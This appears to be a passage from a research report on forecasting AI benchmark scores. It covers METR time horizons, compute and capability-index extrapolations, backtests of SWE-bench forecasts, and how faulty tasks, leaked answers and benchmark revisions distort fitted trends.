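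For trends that nobody understands well, Alexander suggests Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will on average last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted T years will last at least y more with probability T/(T + y). Dating the trend from 2019 gives T = 7, so the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. This result depends heavily on the starting date. Treating the faster growth since 2024 as a separate trend gives T = 2 and raises the chance to 50%. The rule also gives no estimate of the ceiling, which is what a forecaster of horizons most needs.

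Continued growth on METR's tasks may not carry over to other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November update, models did worse where success depends on judgment. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

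In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the trend with data from inside AI companies. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates made by converting a capability index into METR-style horizons are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. A constant 33-fold gap would set the trend back by only about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace. Naam's more serious finding is that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, although five months is also a short series.

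### How reliable the horizons are

The estimated horizons of the best models depend heavily on the method. METR examined this in March for Claude Opus 4.6, where the fitted curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. When METR replaced the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the curve could then drop more steeply and crossed 50% earlier. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the 12-hour estimate by 40%, to just over seven hours.

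Task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest estimates are likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction lowers these horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. Even a 60% cut would leave Opus 4.6 at 4.8 hours, still above the sigmoid's ceiling.

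Errors in the estimated human task times affect the trend less than the individual horizons. If every task took people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon would double, but the logarithms would all rise by the same amount and the slope would not change. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, in which case the error would grow with task length and could change the doubling time.

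A more basic assumption is that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, the same for all models, and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. To test this approach, they split the task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Their predictions were more accurate than those from a version of METR's method on all 12 measures.

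The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The change mostly affects GPT-4-era models, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the methods nearly agree, so the case against the 200-minute plateau is unaffected.

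Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth but interpret it differently. Their model also gives each AI an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into time. After rescaling, these scores match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The straight line on METR's chart may therefore show ability rising steadily, with human time as only an approximate unit of ability.

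### Too few long tasks

The formula for the time horizon has no upper limit, but the tasks used to measure it have a maximum length. METR needs tasks that a model often fails to find the length at which it succeeds half the time. If the model solves most of the longest tasks, many curves fit the results about equally well, and they cross 50% at very different lengths. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extended to 66 hours.

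In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but had measured human times for only five of them. None was longer than 30 hours. In April, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete, and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks.

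That extension will not last long if the trend continues. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 27-hour horizon would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in about 22 months. Even with 32-hour tasks, timing two people on each of 50 tasks would require 3,200 hours of skilled work.

Longer tasks may also change the shape of the trend. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty may not keep rising linearly with the logarithm of human time beyond 30 hours. If it rises more steeply there, horizons could level off while ability improves as fast as before. If it is flat, as it is between two and 30 minutes, a small gain in ability could look like a large jump in the horizon. An S-curve fitted to the horizons alone could not show whether AI progress had slowed or the tasks had changed.

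## Forecasting from training compute and general capability

The curves so far use only the release date as input. Forecasters can instead use training compute or general capability, which give them more data than the record scores on a single test.

### The two steps of a compute forecast

The first step projects training compute. At the nine-month doubling time mentioned earlier, the base-10 logarithm of compute rises in a straight line by g = 0.40 a year:

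log10 C(t) = c + gt.

The second step maps this logarithm to a score with an S-curve:

p = σ(a log10 C + b).

Here a is the gain in log-odds from ten times more compute, and b sets the overall level. Suppose models trained with 10^24 FLOP score 20% and models trained with 10^25 FLOP score 50%. The log-odds have risen by 1.39, so a is 1.39, and the same rise again gives 80% at 10^26 FLOP. Each tenfold increase takes two and a half years, so the score would climb from 20% to 80% in five years.

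Putting the first equation into the second gives

p(t) = σ(agt + ac + b),

which is a logistic curve in time, with growth rate ag and a ceiling of 100%. An exponential compute trend therefore leads to a bounded score, and a forecaster does not have to choose between the two. The difference from an ordinary logistic curve is where the constants come from. The ordinary curve takes its growth rate from a few record scores. A compute forecast takes g from a separate series of training runs, and a from every model with known compute, including those that set no record. It can also use outside information. If a chip shortage halved the growth of compute, the compute forecast would slow at once, while the ordinary curve would carry on unchanged until new scores arrived.

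The weak point is that b drifts upwards over time, because better algorithms raise scores at the same compute. Ho and colleagues estimated this effect on their capability index. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, capability rose by an average of 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Better algorithms added a further 0.30 units a year at the frontier, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year. With compute doubling every nine months, its growth adds only about 0.16 units a year, so a fixed compute curve would miss most of the progress. These estimates are rough, because the yearly reduction in compute ranges from none to fiftyfold depending on the model family.

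Fitting one curve to models from different years partly hides the problem. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the fitted slope a includes both effects and is too steep. The forecast works as long as compute and algorithms keep improving at the same relative rates.

### Aggregate scores and single tasks

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, Owen (2024) used curves to predict scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, from the training compute of public models in several families. When he extrapolated across a tenfold increase in compute, the average error was about 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset, and about 18 points for individual tasks.

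Averages are easier to predict because independent errors partly cancel, and because sudden jumps on single tasks turn into a smooth rise when they happen at different levels of compute. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports the same problem with single tasks, whose accuracies vary considerably between checkpoints of one training run, especially for small models. Owen's work also suggests that a forecaster who has only low scores, from before the steep part of the S-curve, can hardly tell when that part will begin.

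Developers can forecast their own models' scores much better, because they can keep the training recipe the same and change only the scale. For each of 17 tasks, *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) first predicts from compute how much probability a model will give to the correct answer, then converts this into accuracy with an S-curve. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, the average of the 17 predictions, scaled up to a full set of 22 tasks, was 38.4%. The actual score was 38.7%.

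*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) predicted the scores of a model with 70 billion parameters from those of smaller models. It sorts test questions into clusters, extrapolates only the clusters that improve predictably, and then maps the result back to the full test. The average error across its test sets was 1.55 points, and the largest was 2.68.

Even under these controlled conditions, only a minority of curves fitted to single tasks extrapolate reliably, according to a finding cited by Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They roughly halved the error over an 18-fold increase in compute by measuring how well a partly trained model predicts the words of an expert's solution. This measure is informative even while the model still fails the task, but it requires access to the model, which an outside forecaster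 seldom has before release.

### A common measure of capability

Outside a single company, the same compute can produce very different models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, dealt with this by putting capability between compute and score:

S = θ log C + ν,

log-odds of the score = βS + α.

S is the model's capability. The constants θ and ν differ between model families, because some developers turn compute into capability more efficiently, while α and β depend only on the benchmark. A family usually has three to five models, too few to fit a reliable curve, but α and β can be estimated from all families at once.

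To measure S, they collected standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted averages of scores that capture most of the differences between models. The first component was close to an overall average and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9).

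Ruan and colleagues then accurately predicted GPT-4's results on agent tasks from models weaker than GPT-3.5. They used GPT-4's known scores on simpler tests, so the prediction was across models rather than across time. Forecasting the results of a model that doesn't exist yet also requires forecasting its capability.

### Six routes from date or compute to a score

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues backtested methods that predict benchmark scores from either release date or training compute. Some methods predicted the score directly, and others first predicted one of two capability measures. One measure is PC-1, the first component from Ruan and colleagues' method. PC-1 stops rising once models have saturated the benchmarks used to calculate it. The other measure is the Elo rating, which has no maximum and comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models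 and pick the one they prefer.

For the direct routes, they fitted an S-curve to the frontier models. For the others, they fitted a straight line to predict the capability of frontier models from date or compute, and then an S-curve to predict score from capability, using all models. For models with unusually long training, they counted only the compute that an efficient training run would need for the same result.

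The backtest covered six benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and the hardest level of MATH. The table gives the RMSE for frontier models across the expanding windows, with scores as fractions.

| Starting point | Direct | Through PC-1 | Through Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| Training compute | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.197 |

The best route, from date through PC-1, missed by about 8 points, and the worst, from compute through Elo, missed by about 20. The date predicted scores better than compute did, whether the route went through PC-1 or Elo. This fits the estimates of algorithmic progress above, because the date reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs.

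The ranking changes when the task is to predict the score of any model, not just a frontier model. When Pimpale and colleagues tested each predictor across all models, release date had the largest error, with an RMSE of 0.146, compared with 0.102 for compute, 0.080 for Elo and 0.068 for PC-1. Companies release small and large models at the same time, so a release date is informative about the best model available but much less so about an arbitrary one.

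Very few data points support the main table. The 38 models were split into four groups, so each test group had only nine or ten, and only the frontier models among them counted. Pimpale and colleagues skipped any group without a frontier model and warned that the errors were noisy. When forecasting from the date, the 1.3-point gap between using PC-1 and using Elo is therefore too small to rank the two methods. The poor result for forecasting from compute through Elo may come from one or two bad early fits. Some test windows lasted only two months, so the backtest provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead. It also leaves out a naive forecast, which could do well over two months.

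### How the SWE-bench forecasts turned out

For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used the route from date through Elo, because developers rarely disclose compute and some frontier models lacked the scores that PC-1 requires. They made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified. One was for the best published results, which often come from elaborate software around the model, with special prompts and repeated attempts. The other was for a simple agent with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks with their simple agent and 62.2% with the best public one.

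| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best published score, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% |
| Simple agent, January 2026 | 54% | 76.8% (February list) |
| Best published score reaches 90% | March 2026 | April 2026 |
| Simple agent reaches 90% | January 2028 | by September 2026 |

The forecast for the best published score was 6 points too high. *SWE-bench Verified*, There's AI For That's list of mostly company-reported results, shows no score above the 80.9% that Claude Opus 4.5 reached in November 2025 until Claude Opus 4.7 reached 87.6% in April 2026. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic made available only to selected organisations that month, scored 93.9% according to Steel.dev. The forecast date for 90% was therefore about a month early, well within its 95% interval of October 2025 to September 2027.

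The forecast for a simple agent was about 23 points too low. gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) describes a ranking in which every model gets only a command line and a basic loop for calling it. Claude Opus 4.5 led with 76.8%, the same figure as in the example series. By 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with a similar agent, 16 months before the date forecast for reaching 90%.

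These agents are not identical to the one in the forecast, which also stopped after 50 messages, but that can hardly explain such a large miss. Pimpale and colleagues expected a gap of 33 points between simple and elaborate agents, and the actual gap was about 4. One likely reason is that newer models reason step by step on their own, which reduces the need for elaborate software. The forecast was based almost entirely on models from before this change, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that this might make it too low. The backtest could not have revealed the problem, because its data came from the same period.

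They also forecast scores on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, from eight models' scores. They expected AI to match human experts on it around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

### Upper boundaries for a given amount of compute

The drift in b is easier to see with thousands of models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 5,000 existing evaluations of open-weight models and some 2,400 new ones. Many of these models start from the same base model and differ only in their later training, so they have the same pre-training compute but different scores. Instead of an average curve, Zhang and colleagues fitted an upper boundary, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute stay below:

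boundary = y0 + L σ(a + βz), where z = log10 C.

The floor y0 and the height L are free parameters, so the ceiling can be below 100%. At 10^24 FLOP, the boundary is 83% on IFEval (instruction following), 56% on MMLU-Pro (knowledge), 54% on the hardest level of MATH and 42% on GPQA.

To test whether the boundary moves over time, they divided the models into four periods, the last three covering one quarter each from July 2024 to March 2025. They fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the old boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%, so at most about 4% exceeded it. Newer models exceeded the boundary more often in mathematics and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval.

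This is good evidence that the boundary moves slowly on some tests, but it doesn't show how well the curves forecast over a long range. Zhang and colleagues tested the curves only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so no forecast reached beyond the largest known models. The periods are also short. Even if the required compute falls sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, it falls by only about 36% in three months. A boundary that ignores compute did only somewhat worse than the S-curve, with an average coverage error of 3.6 points compared with 2.2.

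The newly evaluated models, released up to March 2026, allow a test over a longer period. Most of the boundaries from the older data still lay above the best new scores, with mathematics again the main exception. The rise in mathematics came mostly from models trained with a lot of compute.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a boundary that depends on model size and date. For models with 13 billion parameters, this boundary rose from 3% to 94% on MATH and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro over the period of the data. The rise on MMLU-Pro doesn't necessarily contradict a stable compute boundary, because developers now train models of the same size on far more text, which takes more compute. In mathematics, however, a compute curve needs an extra term for time, so the forecaster again has to extrapolate a trend over time.

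### Joining short series into a long one

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates with new results, is based on Ho and colleagues' method. It connects the scales of two benchmarks through models that took both. Suppose model A solves 50% of an easy benchmark, model B solves 88% of it and 50% of a hard one, and model C solves 88% of the hard one. On the log-odds scale, 88% is two units above 50%. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, B is two units above A and C is two units above B, so C is four units above A even though A and C never took the same benchmark.

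The actual calculation fits all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives current totals of 59 benchmarks and 264 models. It also describes how Epoch rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero and the highest achievable score on a benchmark with known errors counts as 100%.

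The calculation uses neither dates nor compute, yet frontier capability rises roughly linearly over time. Ho and colleagues also found that the index predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizons well (R² = 0.85). Under their conversion, growth of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a horizon that doubles about every four months, close to METR's November 2026 estimate of 3.6 months. However, the current index does not independently confirm that trend, because METR's horizons are among its 59 inputs.

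### The break at the first reasoning models

A single straight line does not fit the whole period. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 index points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The estimated rate was 6 points a year before that, and also among models without reasoning training through to February 2025. The faster rate is based on 13 record-setting models and the slower one on 10.

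Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) backtested eight curves with expanding windows and compared them mainly by their errors up to six months ahead. Separate lines for reasoning and other models did best on the general index, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index. A single line did best on WeirdML, a machine-learning test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. On each of the first three measures, several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the separate lines, so Epoch could not determine an exact growth rate.

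The date of the break is uncertain too. Ho and colleagues' automatic search placed it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, with growth rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The same search found accelerations in 38% of simulated series that had none. But Epoch's current data somewhat support the earlier date. The record score among models without reasoning training rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months to April 2024, then by 10 points in less than 11 months. The average of 6 points a year therefore combines a nearly flat year with a fast one. The scores of early models are imprecise, though, with a 90% interval of 121 to 130 for the original GPT-4.

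Whatever its cause, the change would have made a forecast from mid-2024 much too low. A straight line through the five record-setting models from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises by 2.3 points a year and gives 131 for August 2025, when GPT-5 reached 150. Setting GPT-4's score to the bottom of its interval raises the forecast only to 137. The forecast in Ho and colleagues' own test, from September 2024, was only slightly too low, probably because their data went back further and gave a steeper line. Basing each data point on many benchmarks does not help much when the trend has only five data points.

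A recent break is just as hard to measure. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* summarises Anthropic's own version of the index, in which progress accelerated leading up to Claude Mythos Preview. The pace rose by a factor of 1.9 or 4.3, depending on which model marks the break, and the larger factor brings it to 67 points a year. Epoch's public index shows no such jump. Claude Fable 5, a June 2026 model of the same class as Mythos Preview, is half a point above the 14-point line.

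### From an index value back to a score

The forecaster converts an index forecast, C, into a benchmark score with the index's own equation, score = σ(α(C − D)), where α is the benchmark's slope and D is its difficulty. Since C rises linearly, the score again follows a logistic curve in time, whose growth rate is α times the yearly rise in C. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, D = 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so its expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 index points. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so the same rise takes about 35 points. If the index grows by 14 points a year, the rise takes 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. At 6 points a year, it would take more than twice as long on both.

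Epoch's trend reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176 for a new record model. The table converts these values into expected scores. The last column is for an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and the same slope as ARC-AGI.

| Index value | WeirdML | ARC-AGI | Invented harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 166.2 (lower limit) | 84% | 98.8% | 31% |
| 170.0 (trend) | 88% | 99.4% | 50% |
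| 176.4 (upper limit) | 92% | 99.9% | 79% |

The same uncertainty in the index amounts to one point on a nearly saturated benchmark and 48 points on one that the best models are just starting to solve. Forecasts are therefore most precise for nearly saturated benchmarks, which matter least. On ARC-AGI, by contrast, the mid-2024 forecast's index value of 131 converts to 5%, whereas GPT-5's 150 converts to 72%.

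The table is approximate because the conversion combines slopes from a Bayesian version of the index, which Epoch introduced in November 2026 according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, with a trend based on data from September. The conversion also adds error because individual models deviate from the curve. Ho and colleagues' equation explained an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. In a related test, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest. The median error was below 15% of the true score on 35 of 49 benchmarks.

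SWE-bench Verified is one of the harder benchmarks to forecast this way. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models often do better on it than their general capability suggests, and some Gemini models do worse. Vals AI's list from September 2026 has DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2% with the same agent, although their index values are 155 and 161, about five months of progress apart. Epoch also calculates separate indices for software, mathematics and cybersecurity, which should reduce such errors but use fewer benchmarks. For tests that depend heavily on special skills, Ho and colleagues suggest that extrapolating the benchmark's own scores may work better.

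## Changes in tests and data that break a trend

A forecast from past scores assumes that the test stays the same. But testers change the tasks, the software around the model, the spending per task and the source of the figures. Any of these changes can move a score even when the models have not changed. In a series of four or five points, one change can alter the shape of the whole fitted curve.

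### One model, several scores

Agent software can make a large difference to benchmark scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple agent and 62.2% with the best public one. Tools also matter on mathematics tests. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 20% with eight tries and 32% with a Python tool on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems.

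Spending per task has a similar effect. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared GPT-5.4 at two levels of computation. The higher level raised its GPQA Diamond score by 7.8 points relative to what its SWE-bench score would predict, with no retraining. Models with equal scores can also differ greatly in cost. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026), GPT-5.5 at medium effort matched Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort on a combined index, at about $1,200 compared with $4,800 for Opus. If testers allow more computation each year, part of the rise in scores comes from the extra spending.

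Many series also mix company figures with independent ones. Krakauer took his scores from model cards, technical reports and outside evaluations, and Ho and colleagues note that the external results in their data generally come from running different models with different agent software. Amin found that companies report most frontier scores themselves and that independent checks follow weeks or months later, so the newest point in a series is the most likely to be a company's own figure. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) classifies 64 benchmarks by who produced the scores and finds company-reported results concentrated in the older ones. Moving from an old benchmark to a new one can therefore change the source of the scores as well as the test.

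### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

Of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks in OpenAI's audit, 35.5% had tests that required details the task didn't specify, such as a particular function name. Another 18.8% had tests for features missing from the description. Both faults lower scores because correct solutions fail the tests.

Leaked answers can raise benchmark scores. Every frontier model OpenAI tested for leaks could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them showed prior knowledge of a required parameter from the software's release notes.

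Claude Opus 5 later scored 97.0%, which leaves 15 of the 500 tasks unsolved. Even if all 15 were among the roughly 82 that OpenAI found faulty, Claude Opus 5 must have passed at least about 67 faulty tasks. The score alone doesn't show whether the model had seen the answers or guessed the hidden requirements, or whether some of the tasks were easier than the reviewers thought.

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit of the test's 731 public tasks. An automated pipeline, with a researcher making the final judgment, marked 200 tasks as broken, and human engineers marked 249.

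The record was already above 80%, so this does not imply a ceiling of about 70%. Some of the faults raise scores, because weak tests let incomplete solutions pass. Engineers chose weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the pipeline. Faulty tasks therefore have to be counted by type before the counts can be used to estimate the ceiling.

### New versions under an old name

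Correcting errors in a test can make scores jump without a new model. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) puts the share of problems with errors at 42%, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models while their rankings stayed similar.

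On Tier 4, the hardest part, a forecaster who joins the two versions would be combining scores from different sets of problems. GPT-5.2 Pro set a record of 31% in January, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Between these two scores, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven.

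If no model could get credit for any of those 19 problems, the old ceiling was 62%, and a score of 31% meant solving half of the sound problems. The rise from 31% to 88% is 2.79 in log-odds, and the repair would account for 0.80 of that, or 29%. The real share could be smaller, because some faulty problems may have been solvable. The test conditions also changed. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand through the ChatGPT website but used its standard software for Claude Fable 5.

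METR's time horizons changed in a similar way in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although METR had added no newer model. The trend became steeper because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The old and new trends use slightly different sets of models, but most models appear in both.

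METR moved to new agent software at the same time and tested its effect separately. On the old tasks, the horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and rose from 122 to 164 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR attributes most of the overall change to the new tasks and random variation. Changes to the calculation can also shift horizons without new test results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less.

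### Replacing one score in the example

For November 2025, the SWE-bench Verified series uses Claude Opus 4.5's score of 76.8% with a simple agent, not the 80.9% that Anthropic reported. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives 81% as the record at the end of 2025.

With 80.9%, the gains become 23.5, 8.4 and 4.2 points, which look like a steady approach to a ceiling instead of a slowdown followed by a recovery. Part of the recovery in the original series comes from mixing sources, because that series compares an independent score for November with OpenAI's own 85.1% for April 2026. The gain is 4.2 points between the two company figures and 5.8 points between the two independent ones.

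The table shows new forecasts after replacing one score at a time. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100%, and the steps are equal, as before.

| Score replaced | GM(1,1), July 2026 | GM(1,1), October 2026 | Logistic, July 2026 | Logistic, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0 | 91.7 | 88.9 | 91.4 |
| November 2025: 80.9 for 76.8 | 89.2 | 92.8 | 90.0 | 92.3 |
| April 2026: 82.6 for 85.1 | 85.1 | 88.0 | 87.3 | 89.8 |
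| April 2026: 87.6 for 85.1 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 90.6 | 92.9 |
| April 2026: 93.9 for 85.1 | 98.5 | 105.4 | 94.9 | 96.6 |

The November replacement raises every forecast by about one point. It also lifts the Verhulst model's fitted ceiling from 84.5% to 85.4%, still far below the 97.0% that followed in July.

The April score has much more influence. For a straight line through four equally spaced values y1 to y4, the forecast one step ahead simplifies to

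y5 = y4 + (y3 − y1)/2.

On the log-odds scale, an error in the last score passes into the next forecast in full, an error in the third score counts half, and an error in the second has no effect. The last score has the most influence on the forecast, and independent testers have had the least time to check it.

The April score in the series could arguably be the independent result for GPT-5.5 (82.6%), the company's figure for Claude Opus 4.7 (87.6%) or the score of the restricted Claude Mythos (93.9%) instead. Depending on which is used, the GM(1,1) forecast for July ranges from 85.1% to 98.5%, a spread of about 13 points. With the original data, the GM(1,1) and logistic forecasts differ by less than one point.

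Including Mythos gives the best July forecasts here, but the forecaster should choose the inclusion rule before seeing the outcome. If the aim is to predict the best public model's score, a restricted model like Mythos does not belong in the series. It is still useful as separate evidence, because it showed in April that a score above 90% was possible.

### Plateaus that come from the test

Akhtar and colleagues consider a benchmark saturated only if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test seems to allow. Stagnation requires only that the scores be statistically indistinguishable.

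The formula for their index, introduced earlier, is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s1 − s5)/SE.

Here s1 and s5 are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The calculation uses the square root of the number of tasks as the effective sample size, to stop very large tests from dominating. An S of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation, and one of at least 0.9 as very high. Of the 29 benchmarks that reached 0.7, 14 reached 0.9.

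A high S is poor evidence of a ceiling, as SWE-bench Verified shows. In Amin's data, which end in March 2026, the benchmark's top five scores lie within 1.3 points of each other and the best is 80.9%, which gives S = 0.99. Four months later the record was 97.0%. S is calculated as if the benchmark had about 22 tasks instead of 500, so any gap of less than about seven points between first and fifth place would have counted as high saturation. With all 500 tasks in the formula, S is still 0.77.

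The index also uses the best observed score as its estimate of the ceiling, so it cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues accept that the two are often hard to tell apart.

In a regression on several benchmark properties, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation, with higher S for older benchmarks and those with fewer tasks. The effect of size is partly built into the index, since a smaller test has a larger standard error and so a higher S for the same gap. The effect of age is more informative, although the simple trend with age noted earlier was weak. Citation counts had no significant relationship with saturation after controlling for age.

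Private test sets did not seem to reduce saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had one, too few to support the paper's advice that secrecy offers little long-term protection. The comparison of 31 open-ended and 28 multiple-choice benchmarks is stronger, and it also showed no meaningful difference. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age.

One reason a test can cause a plateau is that its easy tasks stop separating models first. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) model a task as most informative when its difficulty is close to the best models' capability. As models improve, differences in their scores depend on a shrinking group of hard tasks. Faulty tasks stay in that group because good models keep failing them, so they make up a growing share of the remaining failures.

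A simple equation shows what this does to a fitted ceiling. If a share q of the tasks rejects every correct solution, then

observed score = (1 − q) × share of sound tasks solved.

If a share q = 0.16 of the tasks is flawed, scores level off at 84% even if the models solve every sound task. A curve with a free ceiling will then tend towards 84%, which reflects the flawed tasks rather than a limit on the models. A curve with its ceiling fixed at 100% can fit the same flattening only as slower progress, so it will underestimate the growth rate. Repairing the tasks makes both fits obsolete, and leaked answers can too.

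In the example, the Verhulst model put the ceiling at 84.5%, and subtracting OpenAI's faulty tasks from the total happened to give a similar figure, 83.6%. Both were at least 12 points too low, but a forecaster in April 2026 could have taken their agreement as confirmation.

### Linking one test to another

When a new version replaces an old one, a forecaster can estimate how the scales relate by using models that took both. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, fits a straight line,

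g(new score) = α + β g(old score),

where g is the chosen scale, such as a logarithm or the log-odds. If β is 1, the new test only shifts every score by a constant on that scale, so the old growth rate still applies. Any other slope changes the growth rate as well.

For seven models with horizons on both of METR's suites, Costa fitted the logarithm of the new horizon against that of the old one and found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A doubling on the old suite corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 days that METR found with the new suite, although the two calculations use much of the same data. Leaving out one model at a time gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. The fit treats the old horizons as exact, which tends to make the slope too low.

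Costa's second comparison used six models that had taken both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. The answer depended on the scale:

| Scale | Slope |
|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.976 |
| Probit (based on the normal curve) | 1.043 |
| Raw percentage | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.984 |

The first and third results are compatible. Suppose the new test lowers every score by one unit of log-odds. A rise from 80% to 90% on the old test then becomes a rise from 60% to 77% on the new one, which is 17 points instead of 10 for the same increase in log-odds. A forecaster using a logistic curve could keep the growth rate and move the curve to a later date, but a forecaster using a straight line in percentages would need a steeper line.

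With only six models, the 95% interval for the slope on the log-odds scale runs from 0.793 to 1.159, which is too wide to establish that the slope is 1. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and answer options and demands more reasoning, so Costa treats the result as a test of linking assumptions and does not claim that the two benchmarks measure the same ability.

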